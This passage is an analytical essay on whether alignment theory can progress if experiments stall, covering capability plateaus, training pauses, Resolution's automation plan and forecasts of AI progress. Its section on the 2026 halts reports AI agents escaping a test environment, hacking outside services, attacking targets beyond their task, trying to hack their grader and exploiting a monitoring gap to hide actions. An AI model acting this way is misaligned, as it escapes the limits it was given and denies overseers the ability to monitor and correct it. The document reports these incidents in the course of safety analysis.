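Newcomers could help more than a little. In the worked example, the lead time is 2 to 12 years and three years are available. If each line of theory would be enough by itself and their lead times are independent, the chance that at least one line finishes in time depends on what the newcomers do and how soon they are ready.

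| What the newcomers do | Ready immediately | Ready after a year of training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one existing line) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Start one new line | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Start nine new lines | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Double the speed of the existing line | 0.40 | 0.30 |

New lines of research are valuable only if the newcomers can start at once. After a year of training they have two years left, and no line in the example takes less than two. Helping an existing theorist still triples the chance of success after the same delay. The doubling is Soares's rough guess at what good support can do. The real gain is probably smaller, because the example ignores the time theorists would spend teaching. The example also assumes that the lines are independent, which is generous because they may all be slow for the same reason.

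Resolution was founded partly on the opposite view, that partial success in one research area will fill gaps left by partial success in another. For instance, singular learning theory might show when to intervene in training but not which behaviour to aim for, and research on supervision could supply that aim. Resolution's founders argue that if superintelligence is a few years away, separate organisations that share ideas every six months would have time for very few exchanges.

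Resolution's plan comes from people raising money for a large organisation, though it draws on experience of working across two groups. Soares's evidence is also personal experience. The two views are more compatible than they look, since Resolution intends to give each research director substantial autonomy, and Soares never denied that later researchers could combine what the pioneers had found. They disagree mostly about how soon researchers can do this.

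Most displaced experimenters would not bring the skill that theory lacks most. David Africa argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026) that the main bottleneck in alignment research is turning vague concerns into precise, workable questions and judging which questions matter. His team had not found the right precise questions for three of its five research agendas. Skilled experimenters could help test a proposed definition, but they may be no better than anyone else at finding one.

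Teachers are scarce too. Resolution reports a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams and does not plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring, but it wants experimenters and engineers who would like to work more rigorously. Taking such roles seems more realistic for most displaced researchers than founding new theories, at least if the stall lasts only a few years.

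### Which results people can check

AI systems could add far more labour than displaced experimenters could. But people can safely use that labour only if they can tell good results from bad ones. In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates three kinds of work by how people evaluate it.

In what Carlsmith calls "number go up" work, a clear quantitative measure shows whether a change helped, and a developer can train an AI system directly on that measure. In normal science, people have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. They still have a good record of settling such questions, which Carlsmith attributes to experiments and to formal methods such as mathematical proof. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue. His examples are philosophy and futurism, where he notes that disagreement is much more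 persistent than in the sciences.

Carlsmith classes much of alignment theory as conceptual, including attempts to understand agency and to formalise concepts. A single project can also be partly conceptual and partly formal. Once someone has stated a theorem in agent foundations, it belongs with formal methods, but whether its definitions capture what matters is a conceptual question that a proof does not answer.

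Research that is hard to check can cause trouble even if the AI system producing it isn't trying to deceive anyone. The system may learn to produce work that looks good to the evaluator, or the evaluator may not know what to make of the result. Carlsmith is therefore most optimistic about automating empirical alignment research first. Large numbers of automated researchers could then test methods for supervising AI systems and predicting how they generalise, and people could use the best methods to evaluate conceptual work.

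If empirical research stalls because its measurements have stopped working, Carlsmith's way of making AI-generated conceptual research trustworthy stalls too. This is a problem for anyone who expects AI-driven theory to replace stalled experiments. AI systems could still prove theorems, but people would have to judge the definitions largely without help.

### What AI systems did in 2026

AI systems made progress in 2026 on work that people could check by measurement or proof, but there is much less evidence that they progressed on work that rests on argument.

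Anthropic had its model Claude train other models, without human direction, to improve their scores on public benchmarks for common alignment failures such as deception and sycophancy. This is close to Carlsmith's first class. Anthropic chose these failures partly because benchmarks for them already existed, and contrasted them with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as finding out what a model knows but does not report. It also considered the benchmarked tasks safer to automate, citing Bowkis and colleagues' argument that an automated researcher can be dangerous where flawed human judgment lets its errors through. Most agent foundations research is hard to supervise and carries this risk.

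Mathematics shows how much difference a reliable check makes. In February, OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research-level questions written by experts. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company thought after expert feedback that at least five were probably correct. Experts had found an error in one that OpenAI had been confident about and were still reviewing several others, so checking the proofs was taking longer than writing them had.

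In August, OpenAI released solutions to ten other problems, with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. All ten had been open for at least a decade (Quartz, 2026), and the Lean files contained no placeholders for unproved steps. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the computing cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000, not counting the work of the people who helped prepare the manuscripts.

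A Lean proof shows that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but somebody still has to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians intended. That is fairly easy for a problem that specialists have discussed for ten years, but much harder for a new definition of corrigibility, where no agreed statement exists and most of the work is choosing one.

Theorists report a similar pattern. In a LessWrong discussion that began in March 2026, *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, one researcher wrote that a colleague tried to hand work to language models at least once per working day on average. The models were most useful for finding known facts, and occasionally they combined several into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. On anything novel they were almost always useless, producing relevant-sounding words that made no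 sense together. A later reply about the newer models Fable and Sol said they were clearly better at what earlier models already did fairly well, but that it was too early to say more. This is the experience of one small team, and it may already be out of date.

Africa made a similar distinction in his forecast from the same month. He expected AI systems to automate nearly all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months, with mathematics perhaps lagging by another 6 to 12. The August results suggest the lag may be shorter. He expected people with AI help to become about twice as productive at turning vague concerns into precise questions, with no larger jump within 18 months. The mathematical results don't count against that second forecast, because other people had already stated the problems.

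How much AI speeds up theory depends on how theorists spend their time. Suppose proofs and calculations take 40 percent of it, and finding the right definitions and questions takes the rest. If AI systems made the proofs and calculations instantaneous, the project would go only about 1.7 times as fast. If they also doubled the speed of finding definitions and questions, it would go about 3.3 times as fast. In the worked example with three years available, the first speed-up raises the chance of finishing from 0.10 to 0.30, and the second raises it to 0.80. The 40 percent is a guess, but the comparison shows why a modest improvement in finding definitions could help more than a further enormous improvement in proving theorems.

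### Resolution's plan to automate theory

Resolution is the largest attempt so far to put this into practice. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory to alignment, launched it under the name Sequent. Its head, Geoffrey Irving, announced the new name two weeks later in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, because a formal verification startup was already called Sequent. The organisation wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. That would rival Arb Research's total for eight theory agendas, though Resolution will also run experiments and will draw some of its staff from those agendas. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports $108 million in funding, plus $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs.

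The founders want AI systems to do informal mathematics and run experiments while people supply much of the judgment about what is worth doing. They plan to have models from different developers check one another, and to record how experienced researchers make choices so that models can learn from those records. Their main argument for including theory is that ideas are then checked in two different ways. An experiment may refute a claim that seemed proven, and when a proof fails, it may show that a pattern in the data was due to chance.

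This should make automated research more reliable, but it also makes the plan depend on experiments. The founders expect their proofs to concern simplified versions of real systems, so they say an experiment could always add confidence, even after a formal proof. If experiments stopped being informative, Resolution would lose one of its two filters just when it most needed theory to make up for the lost evidence.

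The founders are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are not scheming against them. They suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and they expect some mistakes to be very hard to catch in work that relies on a researcher's taste. Gillen, whose team joined partly to see whether AI could speed up its research, is also unsure how much it will help.

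### What each kind of theory needs

Some kinds of theory would lose more than others if experiments stopped. Agent foundations could continue longest, but its results are the hardest to check. Work on how networks learn needs trained networks throughout, although small ones are often enough. Research on estimating a network's behaviour from its weights produces well-defined mathematical problems, and Resolution notes that it has already generated conjectures that complexity theorists might settle. Proofs about debate need no model, but a proof that honest debate is the best strategy has little value if training never produces honest debaters.

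| Kind of theory | Evidence | People | AI labour | Without new experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Little at first; tests on people or existing models once a theory makes claims | A few researchers able to find new definitions | Can help with proofs; people must judge the definitions by argument | Continues, with a growing risk of undetected error |
| Theories of how networks learn | Trained networks at every stage | Mathematicians working with experimenters | Can help with proofs and experiments, and people can check both | Slows early |
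| Estimates from weights | Weights of small networks, and sampling to compare against | Mathematicians and complexity theorists | Well suited to precisely stated conjectures | Continues on mathematical problems, but cannot show that methods work on large networks |
| Debate and other supervision theory | None for the proofs; human judges and capable models for the assumptions | Complexity and game theorists, with experimenters | Can help with proofs; the assumptions need experiments | Proofs continue, but their relevance stays uncertain |

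## A capabilities plateau

In a capabilities plateau, the best AI systems stop becoming substantially more capable for a long period, although nobody has forbidden progress. Theorists would keep almost everything they need, including existing models to test ideas on and AI systems that can help with proofs. The reason progress had stopped would determine how much time they gained and which theories still applied afterwards.

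### Three kinds of plateau

AI companies have made models more capable partly by using more chips, electricity, data and money every year, and any of these could run short. A *resource plateau* would probably set in gradually. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power brings the same gain in capability, and a company that starts with 1 unit of computing power can add only 9 units a year. It reaches 10 units after one year, but needs another ten years to reach 100 and make the same gain again. New power stations, new chip factories or a way of training that uses fewer resources would end the plateau. People would probably see the power stations and factories coming, since they take years to build.

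In a *method plateau*, companies have plenty of chips, but larger training runs improve their models little. Developers train a neural network to predict text and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for success, mostly on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. One ability they may lack is learning from experience. In July, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, introduced a test of this ability that uses a complex board game. The first results suggested that AI systems struggle with it. A new idea would end a method plateau, but nobody could predict when, because the idea might come from a small group and need no new buildings.

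Reasoning models, which work through a long series of steps before they answer, show how much a new method can change the pace of progress. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year, while the best reasoning models have gained 14 a year since September 2024. GPT-4.5, the last non-reasoning model to set a record among its kind, scored 137.6 in February 2025, two months after the reasoning model o1 had scored 142.7. Extending both trends to the start of 2027 gives about 147 for the older method and 170 for the newer one. Reasoning models may not explain the whole change, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, months before the first one came out. The older method had not reached a plateau, but plans based on its pace would soon have been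 badly wrong.

Models might also level off near human performance. They learn much of what they know from human writing, and people judge much of their work, so they could become as good as the best people and then stop improving. Such a *human-level plateau* would be uneven: models could keep improving at mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, but would level off in work such as strategy or philosophy, where only people can judge the result. Businesses would still use the models widely, perhaps running millions of copies. The plateau would end if developers found a way to reward work that was better than their judges could recognise. The copies could help developers search for a way to do this, so the plateau might be quite unstable.

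### Experiments on models that stop changing

A plateau need not stall empirical alignment research, and might speed it up for some years. Epoch AI's trend data include thirteen record-setting reasoning models between September 2024 and June 2026, or one every 53 days on average. When a team spends six months studying the strongest model, about three stronger ones have usually appeared by the time it finishes. During a plateau, the model would still be current. Other teams could repeat the work, test rival explanations on the same model, and follow its behaviour in ordinary use for years. Slow measurements, such as running the millions of tests needed to rule out a very rare failure, would also become more practical.

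Empirical alignment research stalls once researchers can learn little more from existing models about the systems that matter. Some failures may appear only in stronger systems. Researchers can train a weaker model to imitate such a failure, but then they are studying a failure they designed, which may differ from the real one.

If the plateau ended with a different kind of system, experimenters could also find that little of what they had learned in ten years of studying the internals of today's networks carried over. That is much less of a worry in a resource plateau, where the next models would probably be larger versions of the current ones.

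In a human-level plateau, the systems that need to be safe would already be in use, so experiments on them would be directly relevant. But theorists might have less time than a plateau suggests, because companies and governments would keep deploying the models. If misaligned systems of roughly human ability came to run much of the economy and the armed forces, people might be unable to correct them, even if no single system was especially capable. Theory about how large numbers of AI systems interact would then be more urgent than theory about a single superintelligence.

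### Which theories would still apply

A resource plateau is the best case for theories of neural networks. When it ended, developers would probably resume training familiar kinds of network, so mathematicians who had spent the plateau studying how networks learn, or how to estimate rare failures from weights, could apply their results to the new models. During the plateau, they would also have models that weren't changing and experimenters with time to help them.

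A new method would favour agent foundations, which assumes no particular architecture, especially if the method was very different from current ones. Reasoning models changed how developers train and use neural networks, but training still adjusts a network's weights step by step, so a theory of how structures form during that process can still apply. If the network design changed, theorists would have to redo results about particular networks, though the general mathematics of singular learning theory covers many statistical models. If the new system did not learn by adjusting weights at all, most of the remaining useful theory would be agent foundations and perhaps debate, whose proofs are about arguments and judges.

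Agent foundations could still be wrong about the new system, for instance about its goals, and during a method plateau nobody would have such a system to check the theory against.

Theorists might also end the plateau themselves. If progress has stopped because researchers lack some idea about intelligence, someone who studies intelligence in general is fairly well placed to find it. Publishing it could cut short the time the theorist was counting on. Research on corrigibility, or on which designs cannot be safe, seems less likely to have this effect than research on how agents learn and plan. So it would make sense to do the safer work first and think carefully before publishing the rest.

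### How much time a plateau gives

As in a long moratorium, theory becomes more useful in a plateau and usually less urgent. But the plateau could end with little warning. If it has a 10 percent chance of ending each year and three years remain afterwards, the theorist in the worked example has about the same chance of finishing, 0.7, as under a moratorium that might collapse. If only one year remains afterwards, the chance is about 0.56. If only one year remains and the plateau has a 30 percent chance of ending each year, the chance is 0.19.

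In a method plateau, theorists could reasonably fear having only one year to work. Companies might keep building data centres while they waited for a better idea, so enormous computing power would be ready when it came. In a resource plateau, they could not stockpile whatever had run short. Theorists therefore have more reason in a method plateau to produce partial results that developers could use at short notice.

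If capabilities plateau, AI would help with theory about as much as it does now, since better judgment about what to prove would probably have to come from better models. Anthropic reported "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" by its model Claude Mythos 5.2 in a biology exercise, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. For example, the model overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Theorists need much the same judgment when choosing between definitions.

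A plateau also weakens Vladimir_Nesov's argument that people can leave unfinished theories for future AIs to complete. If AIs that can do this do not arrive, people have to finish the theories themselves. They would still get somewhat more help from existing models over time as they learned to use them better and, unless computing power had run short, ran more copies.

### The evidence at the end of 2026

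Public evidence did not show a plateau at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's index was still rising linearly, at 14 points a year, in data it collected on 1 September. The latest model to set a record in those data, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5 in June, slightly above the trend.

Progress inside Anthropic may have been faster still. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR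 saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this assessment, which had changed several times during the investigation.

These findings are hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that the earlier rate may have been unusually low.

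Epoch AI's public scores also suggest caution about treating Anthropic's pace as the pace of the whole field. The best Anthropic models gained about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025 and about 22 a year from then until June 2026, which is close to the speed-up that METR found. But Anthropic also overtook its competitors in the second period. Its best score rose by 15.5 points, while the best score from any company rose by 12.5, so some of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up.

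Still, if the acceleration is real and compounds, a plateau is the wrong thing to plan for. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the report, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation would then give superintelligence within a year. That would be too soon for any theory in the worked example.

Computing power may limit this process more than METR's figures suggest. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, looks at the computing power that researchers use for experiments, as opposed to the power that goes into training the final models. He uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

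(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

where labour includes work by both people and AI systems. If Anthropic increased its research compute in step with the help it got from AI, he calculates, AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration, against METR's estimate of about 80 percent. The formula also shows what a resource limit could do. If research compute stopped growing, ten times as much labour would make progress only about 3.5 times as fast. That would be a considerable drag on AI-driven research, though on this model not a complete stop.

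Toby Ord gives a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". Reinforcement learning started as a small part of the training budget, so companies could increase it much faster than the budget itself. Ord thought reinforcement learning could still grow about tenfold before it used as much computing power as pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, and about tenfold again after that. Once it takes up most of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. He added that it improves only capabilities where success is easy to verify. Ord also expected a small slowdown during 2026, which Epoch AI's data to September do not show. It is too early to test his main prediction.

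Money did not look like the tightest limit on AI capabilities, because growing revenue can pay for more computing power. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd estimates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and an annualised 8 in the part of 2026 he covers. Growth this fast cannot last long, since four more years at the latest rate would multiply revenue by about 4,000.

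Some apparent signs of a plateau are weak. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that Fable 5 cost twice as much as its predecessor and scored 5.7 percent higher on one index. This could reflect diminishing returns, but a model's price is not its development cost, and Fable 5 also set a record on Epoch AI's index.

People have announced the end of scaling before. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an essay from late 2024, quotes Ilya Sutskever, a prominent advocate of scaling, saying "the 2010s were the age of scaling". The essay called it premature to declare model scaling dead, and the record score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 20 points over the next year and a half. Much of that gain came from a new method, so Sutskever may have been partly right about model scaling.

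The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, treats slower, steady and much faster progress as all plausible by 2030. That range seems sensible, though a plateau that begins within the next year looks unlikely.

### Telling a plateau from saturated tests

Scores can also stop rising because the tests have become too easy. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the usual cycle, in which models ace a test soon after its release and researchers write a harder one whose scores aren't comparable. Scores on a saturated test level off near the maximum, and a harder test still separates new models from old ones. In a plateau, scores would level off well below the maximum, and new models would do no better than old ones even on new, hard tests.

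An index that combines many tests stays useful longer, but only if some of those tests remain hard. The 90 percent confidence interval around Epoch AI's score was 2.8 points wide for o1 and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, probably because fewer of the tests still challenge the best models. If the scores flattened while the intervals kept widening, saturation would be the first thing to suspect. METR's time horizons, which rate tasks by how long they take human experts, are a second scale, but they have measurement problems too.

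A few months without a new record on Epoch AI's index are very weak evidence of a plateau. GPT-4 held the record for almost a year from March 2023, and progress then sped up. Even since September 2024, two of the gaps between records have lasted more than three months. A better test is whether new record-setters score below Epoch AI's trend. If the trend is extended to the end of 2026, there is a 90 percent chance that a record-setter released then would score between 166 and 176. One record-setter below that range would hint at slower progress, and several in a row would be much stronger evidence.

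Public scores might also flatten because companies have stopped releasing their best models. In his post on the METR report, thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump, and that the acceleration became clear only when Anthropic's internal models were included. An observer who sees no new public records therefore needs to know what companies are running internally, where capabilities may still be growing.

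The size of training runs would help identify the kind of plateau. If companies keep training larger models that are no better, and competitors catch up with the leader and then stop at the same level, the method has probably reached its limit. If training runs stop growing but each model is still about as good as its size predicts, the plateau is due to a shortage of resources. In a human-level plateau, models would keep improving at proofs and programming, while their scores on work that people judge would stay near those of experts.

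### The case for decades-long work

Some theorists think part of the field should work on problems that take decades, even while AI is advancing quickly. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction* with Garrabrant, made this case in 2023. He combines a forecast about AGI with an argument about how a field should divide its effort, and the argument can be right even if the forecast is wrong.

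Benson-Tilsen forecasts that people will first build AGI by combining a number of significant ideas about intelligence, similar to earlier ones such as search and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. In his view, these ideas depend heavily on a few exceptional thinkers, and many must come in sequence, so adding researchers barely speeds up progress. Rapid growth in computing power therefore doesn't show that AGI is close, because the supply of such thinkers grows much more slowly. He said he had almost no idea how much more understanding was necessary, only that it did not seem to be there yet.

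Benson-Tilsen thought that people who expected AGI soon often argued from the absence of any visible obstacle. He compared this to expecting a bridge to stand because nobody can see a reason for it to fall, when in fact somebody has to engineer it. Others named one missing ingredient, such as self-play, in which a system learns by competing against itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero had already done successfully. He replied that a successful example of an idea may be far less powerful than the general version, and that the competition between organisms in evolution was much richer than a program playing a board game.

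Progress since 2023 has made this forecast look less plausible. Reasoning models, which combined fairly familiar ideas, more than doubled the pace of improvement on Epoch AI's index, and AI systems have begun to contribute to AI research. The forecast could still be right, since much of the measured progress is on tasks whose answers are easy to check. But relying on it alone to justify decades of work would be a large risk.

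The argument about dividing effort requires only a reasonable chance that AGI is decades away. Benson-Tilsen points out that funders can make a collective mistake even when their shared forecast is correct. If each funder supports only the few projects that look best under that forecast, they all choose projects that help within 10 years, and a project that would help in 30 years gets nothing. Researchers then stop proposing slow projects because they expect no funding, so funders see no good ones.

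Suppose Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule holds whether AGI is near or decades away, and success is equally valuable in both cases. Funders should then divide effort in proportion to the probability of each case. If there is a 10 percent chance that AGI is decades away, a tenth of the effort should go to projects for that case. If every funder backed only the likelier case, no effort would go to the other, and the first project there would be worth far more than another project for the likelier case.

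Benson-Tilsen would go further, because he thinks nobody will solve alignment well enough if AGI arrives within five years. On that view, most people working on alignment should be open to research that would take twenty years to help. Empirical researchers who expect current methods to make a difference sooner have good reason to reject such a large shift, but they can still support a smaller one. The people best suited to this slower research are those with little to contribute in the next few years, such as mathematics students still learning the field.

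## A training pause or a moratorium

A *training pause* is a temporary halt or delay in training by one or more developers, while a *moratorium* is an enforced, open-ended ban on training models beyond a set limit. In both cases, unlike in a capabilities plateau, the people who order the halt decide what it covers and when it ends. The scope determines which experiments can continue. The condition for ending the halt affects how much time theorists have and whether anyone needs their results before training can resume.

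### What a halt stops

Even a strict limit on training leaves a good deal of room for alignment experiments.

| What the halt covers | Experiments that continue | Experiments that stop |
|---|---|---|
| One developer's next model | Everything on existing models | Those that need the delayed model |
| The pace of several developers | Everything, with longer to study each model | None, though those on later models have to wait |
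| All training runs above a set size | Tests, fine-tuning, work on internals, small training runs | Large training runs, and work on the models they would have produced |
| Large training runs and research that makes AI more capable | Tests and work on internals, as far as the rules allow | New training methods as well, even on small networks |

A coordinated slowdown could even help experimenters. If record-setting models arrived half as often, one or two would appear during a six-month study instead of about three.

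A cap on training size would barely affect fine-tuning experiments like those on emergent misalignment. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a fragment of text). Fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights on 3 million tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a millionth of a cap of 10²⁴ operations. The cap would stop experiments that require large training runs, such as repeating a frontier run with a different reward to see whether the model still learns to cheat.

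When a ban also covers research, whether an experiment is allowed no longer depends only on how much computing power it uses. A more efficient way to train honest models may also make it more efficient to train models in general.

Two halts at OpenAI in 2026 don't fit this scale, because they also restricted the use of models that already existed.

### The halts of 2026

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately paused inference (running trained models) for frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored restricted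 code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed each workload separately. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to gather evidence about whether the large run would be safe.

These rules could easily stop a safety experiment, since testing whether an agent deceives its overseers usually requires an agent that can act. The strictest rules applied to Astra, an unreleased model that OpenAI thought might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks, and many Astra workloads were still waiting in mid-August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads to the secured environments first but did not exempt them from the rules. Even after workloads resume, the new monitoring will limit research. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 percent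 to the computing power a monitored workload uses, so a team with a fixed budget can run about a sixth fewer monitored experiments.

The September pause was shorter but broader. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the agent's training run. It then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the incident report quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*.

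That phrase is ambiguous. If "with tool-use" applies to the whole list, researchers could still examine the models' internals and question them without tools. If it applies only to inference, all evaluation had to stop. On either reading, the pause covered tests of tool-using agents, the kind of system that had just caused the problem. The statement doesn't exempt safety work in general, but it required OpenAI to confirm that the gap was closed and do more red-teaming before resuming.

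For the red-teaming, teams of OpenAI's AI agents tried to escape. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. So at least some experiments with tool-using agents continued during the pause. After repairs, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI said it would not resume training the model involved in the incident.

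OpenAI wanted to resume training and also judged whether it could. In a separate pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. Stops like these may become routine, since OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

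Anthropic's delay was milder: the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the time was mainly for protecting the model's weights from theft and improving its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Work on existing models could continue.

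Anthropic also announced an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research aimed at making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The wait, as described, doesn't cover safety research, so safety researchers could start work on the new model at once. A two-week head start is useful for a first round of tests, though many alignment experiments take longer.

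Some readers doubted that the delay was a real pause. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computing power for post-training. Jacob Young replied that someone would probably expose such a public deception. But capabilities could keep rising without any deception, since the delay did not cover reinforcement learning on models that Anthropic had already pretrained. RogerDearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment, which could easily do more for alignment than the six-week delay.

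There were commercial reasons for suspicion too. Scientific American noted that an earlier Anthropic call for a pause came just days after the company confidentially filed to go public. Motives are hard to establish from outside, so it is more informative to ask which training runs stopped, where the computing power went, and what has to happen before the runs restart.

By these standards, none of the 2026 halts stalled empirical alignment research. They interrupted particular experiments for days or weeks, and OpenAI's led to security repairs that its engineers could test. No government had imposed a moratorium by the end of the year.

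### How much time a partial halt adds

When only some developers stop, the others keep going. If their pace doesn't change, the halt adds roughly

extra time ≈ min(length of the halt, lead over the best developer outside it)

In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic stops for six weeks and a competitor is three weeks behind, the competitor catches up halfway through the pause, so theoretical research gains only three weeks. Even six weeks would hardly change a theory's chance of being finished, as the worked example showed.

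This is a problem for Amodei's own plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. The plan starts with outside evaluators inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then limit their pace together, which would need government support because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. But on his estimate of the lead, the companies could add at most about a year without China. Two years would require either an agreement with China or a wider lead, which he hopes export controls will protect.

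The formula may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that followers would advance at the same speed without a leader. RogerDearnaley believes that Chinese companies are falling behind because American ones have made distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, much harder. thezvi also thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if the question is whether China would push the frontier forward by itself. If followers mostly copy, a leader that stops also slows them down, but it doesn't slow competitors that can advance independently. Scientific American quotes one sceptic who thought that neither Elon Musk nor China would ever slow down.

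### What the extra time is for

Calls for a pause go back to 2023. Amodei thinks they made little sense then because nobody had a good idea of what to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. On this view, extra time is valuable mainly because experimenters now have models worth studying.

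Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at the open-source AI group EleutherAI, used much the same premise to argue against a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She held that alignment research depends on feedback from real systems. She thought the field's work had been poor in the years before capable language models existed, a period she considered similar to a pause. She also expected hardware to keep improving during a pause, so capabilities could jump when it ended.

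Very few people worked on alignment in those years, so the record is weak evidence about what a larger field could do. It does suggest, though, that theorists find it hard to choose good problems without examples.

The record is also better than she allowed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls already trying to understand AI's risks in 2016 and links to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. That paper described reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without achieving what its designers intended. A decade later, OpenAI listed reward hacking among the behaviours that would create increasingly serious risk. So researchers could identify an important problem long before language models were capable enough to show it in a dangerous form. They did much less to solve it, which supports Belrose's view.

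The best reply is that researchers would still have existing models during a pause. A pause in 2023 would have left them with GPT-4, which nobody understood well. Researchers can still find surprising behavior in a model some time after its release. They first reported emergent misalignment in February 2025, in models including GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released nine months earlier.

Since 2023, the premise Belrose and Amodei share has become a better argument for a pause than against one. In Amodei's account of the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to its task, sacrificed individual members for the group and tried to hack the system that graded it. Nobody could have studied this behavior in the models of 2023. Theorists could also make better use of extra time now, because AI systems can help them with proofs.

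Belrose's argument is stronger against a long moratorium. After ten years without new models, researchers might know the systems of 2026 very well and still be guessing about their successors. Nobody knows how long existing models would remain informative, and "almost endless" is a guess by someone who wants development to continue at a slower pace.

Older models may be more useful to study than the comparison with bacteria suggests. Biologists learned a good deal about human genes from bacteria because humans and bacteria share much of their basic machinery. Findings about how networks learn may also carry over from weak models to strong ones, but findings about deception may not, if deception depends on abilities that only strong models have. Theory could help researchers predict which findings will carry over, and a pause would give them time to test those predictions.

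A pause of a year or two most favours theories that are already close to an experiment. A mathematician who claims to know when a harmful structure forms in a network could ask experimenters to look for it. A debate theorist could find out whether training produces honest debaters. Agent foundations would gain less, because most of its work is further from being testable.

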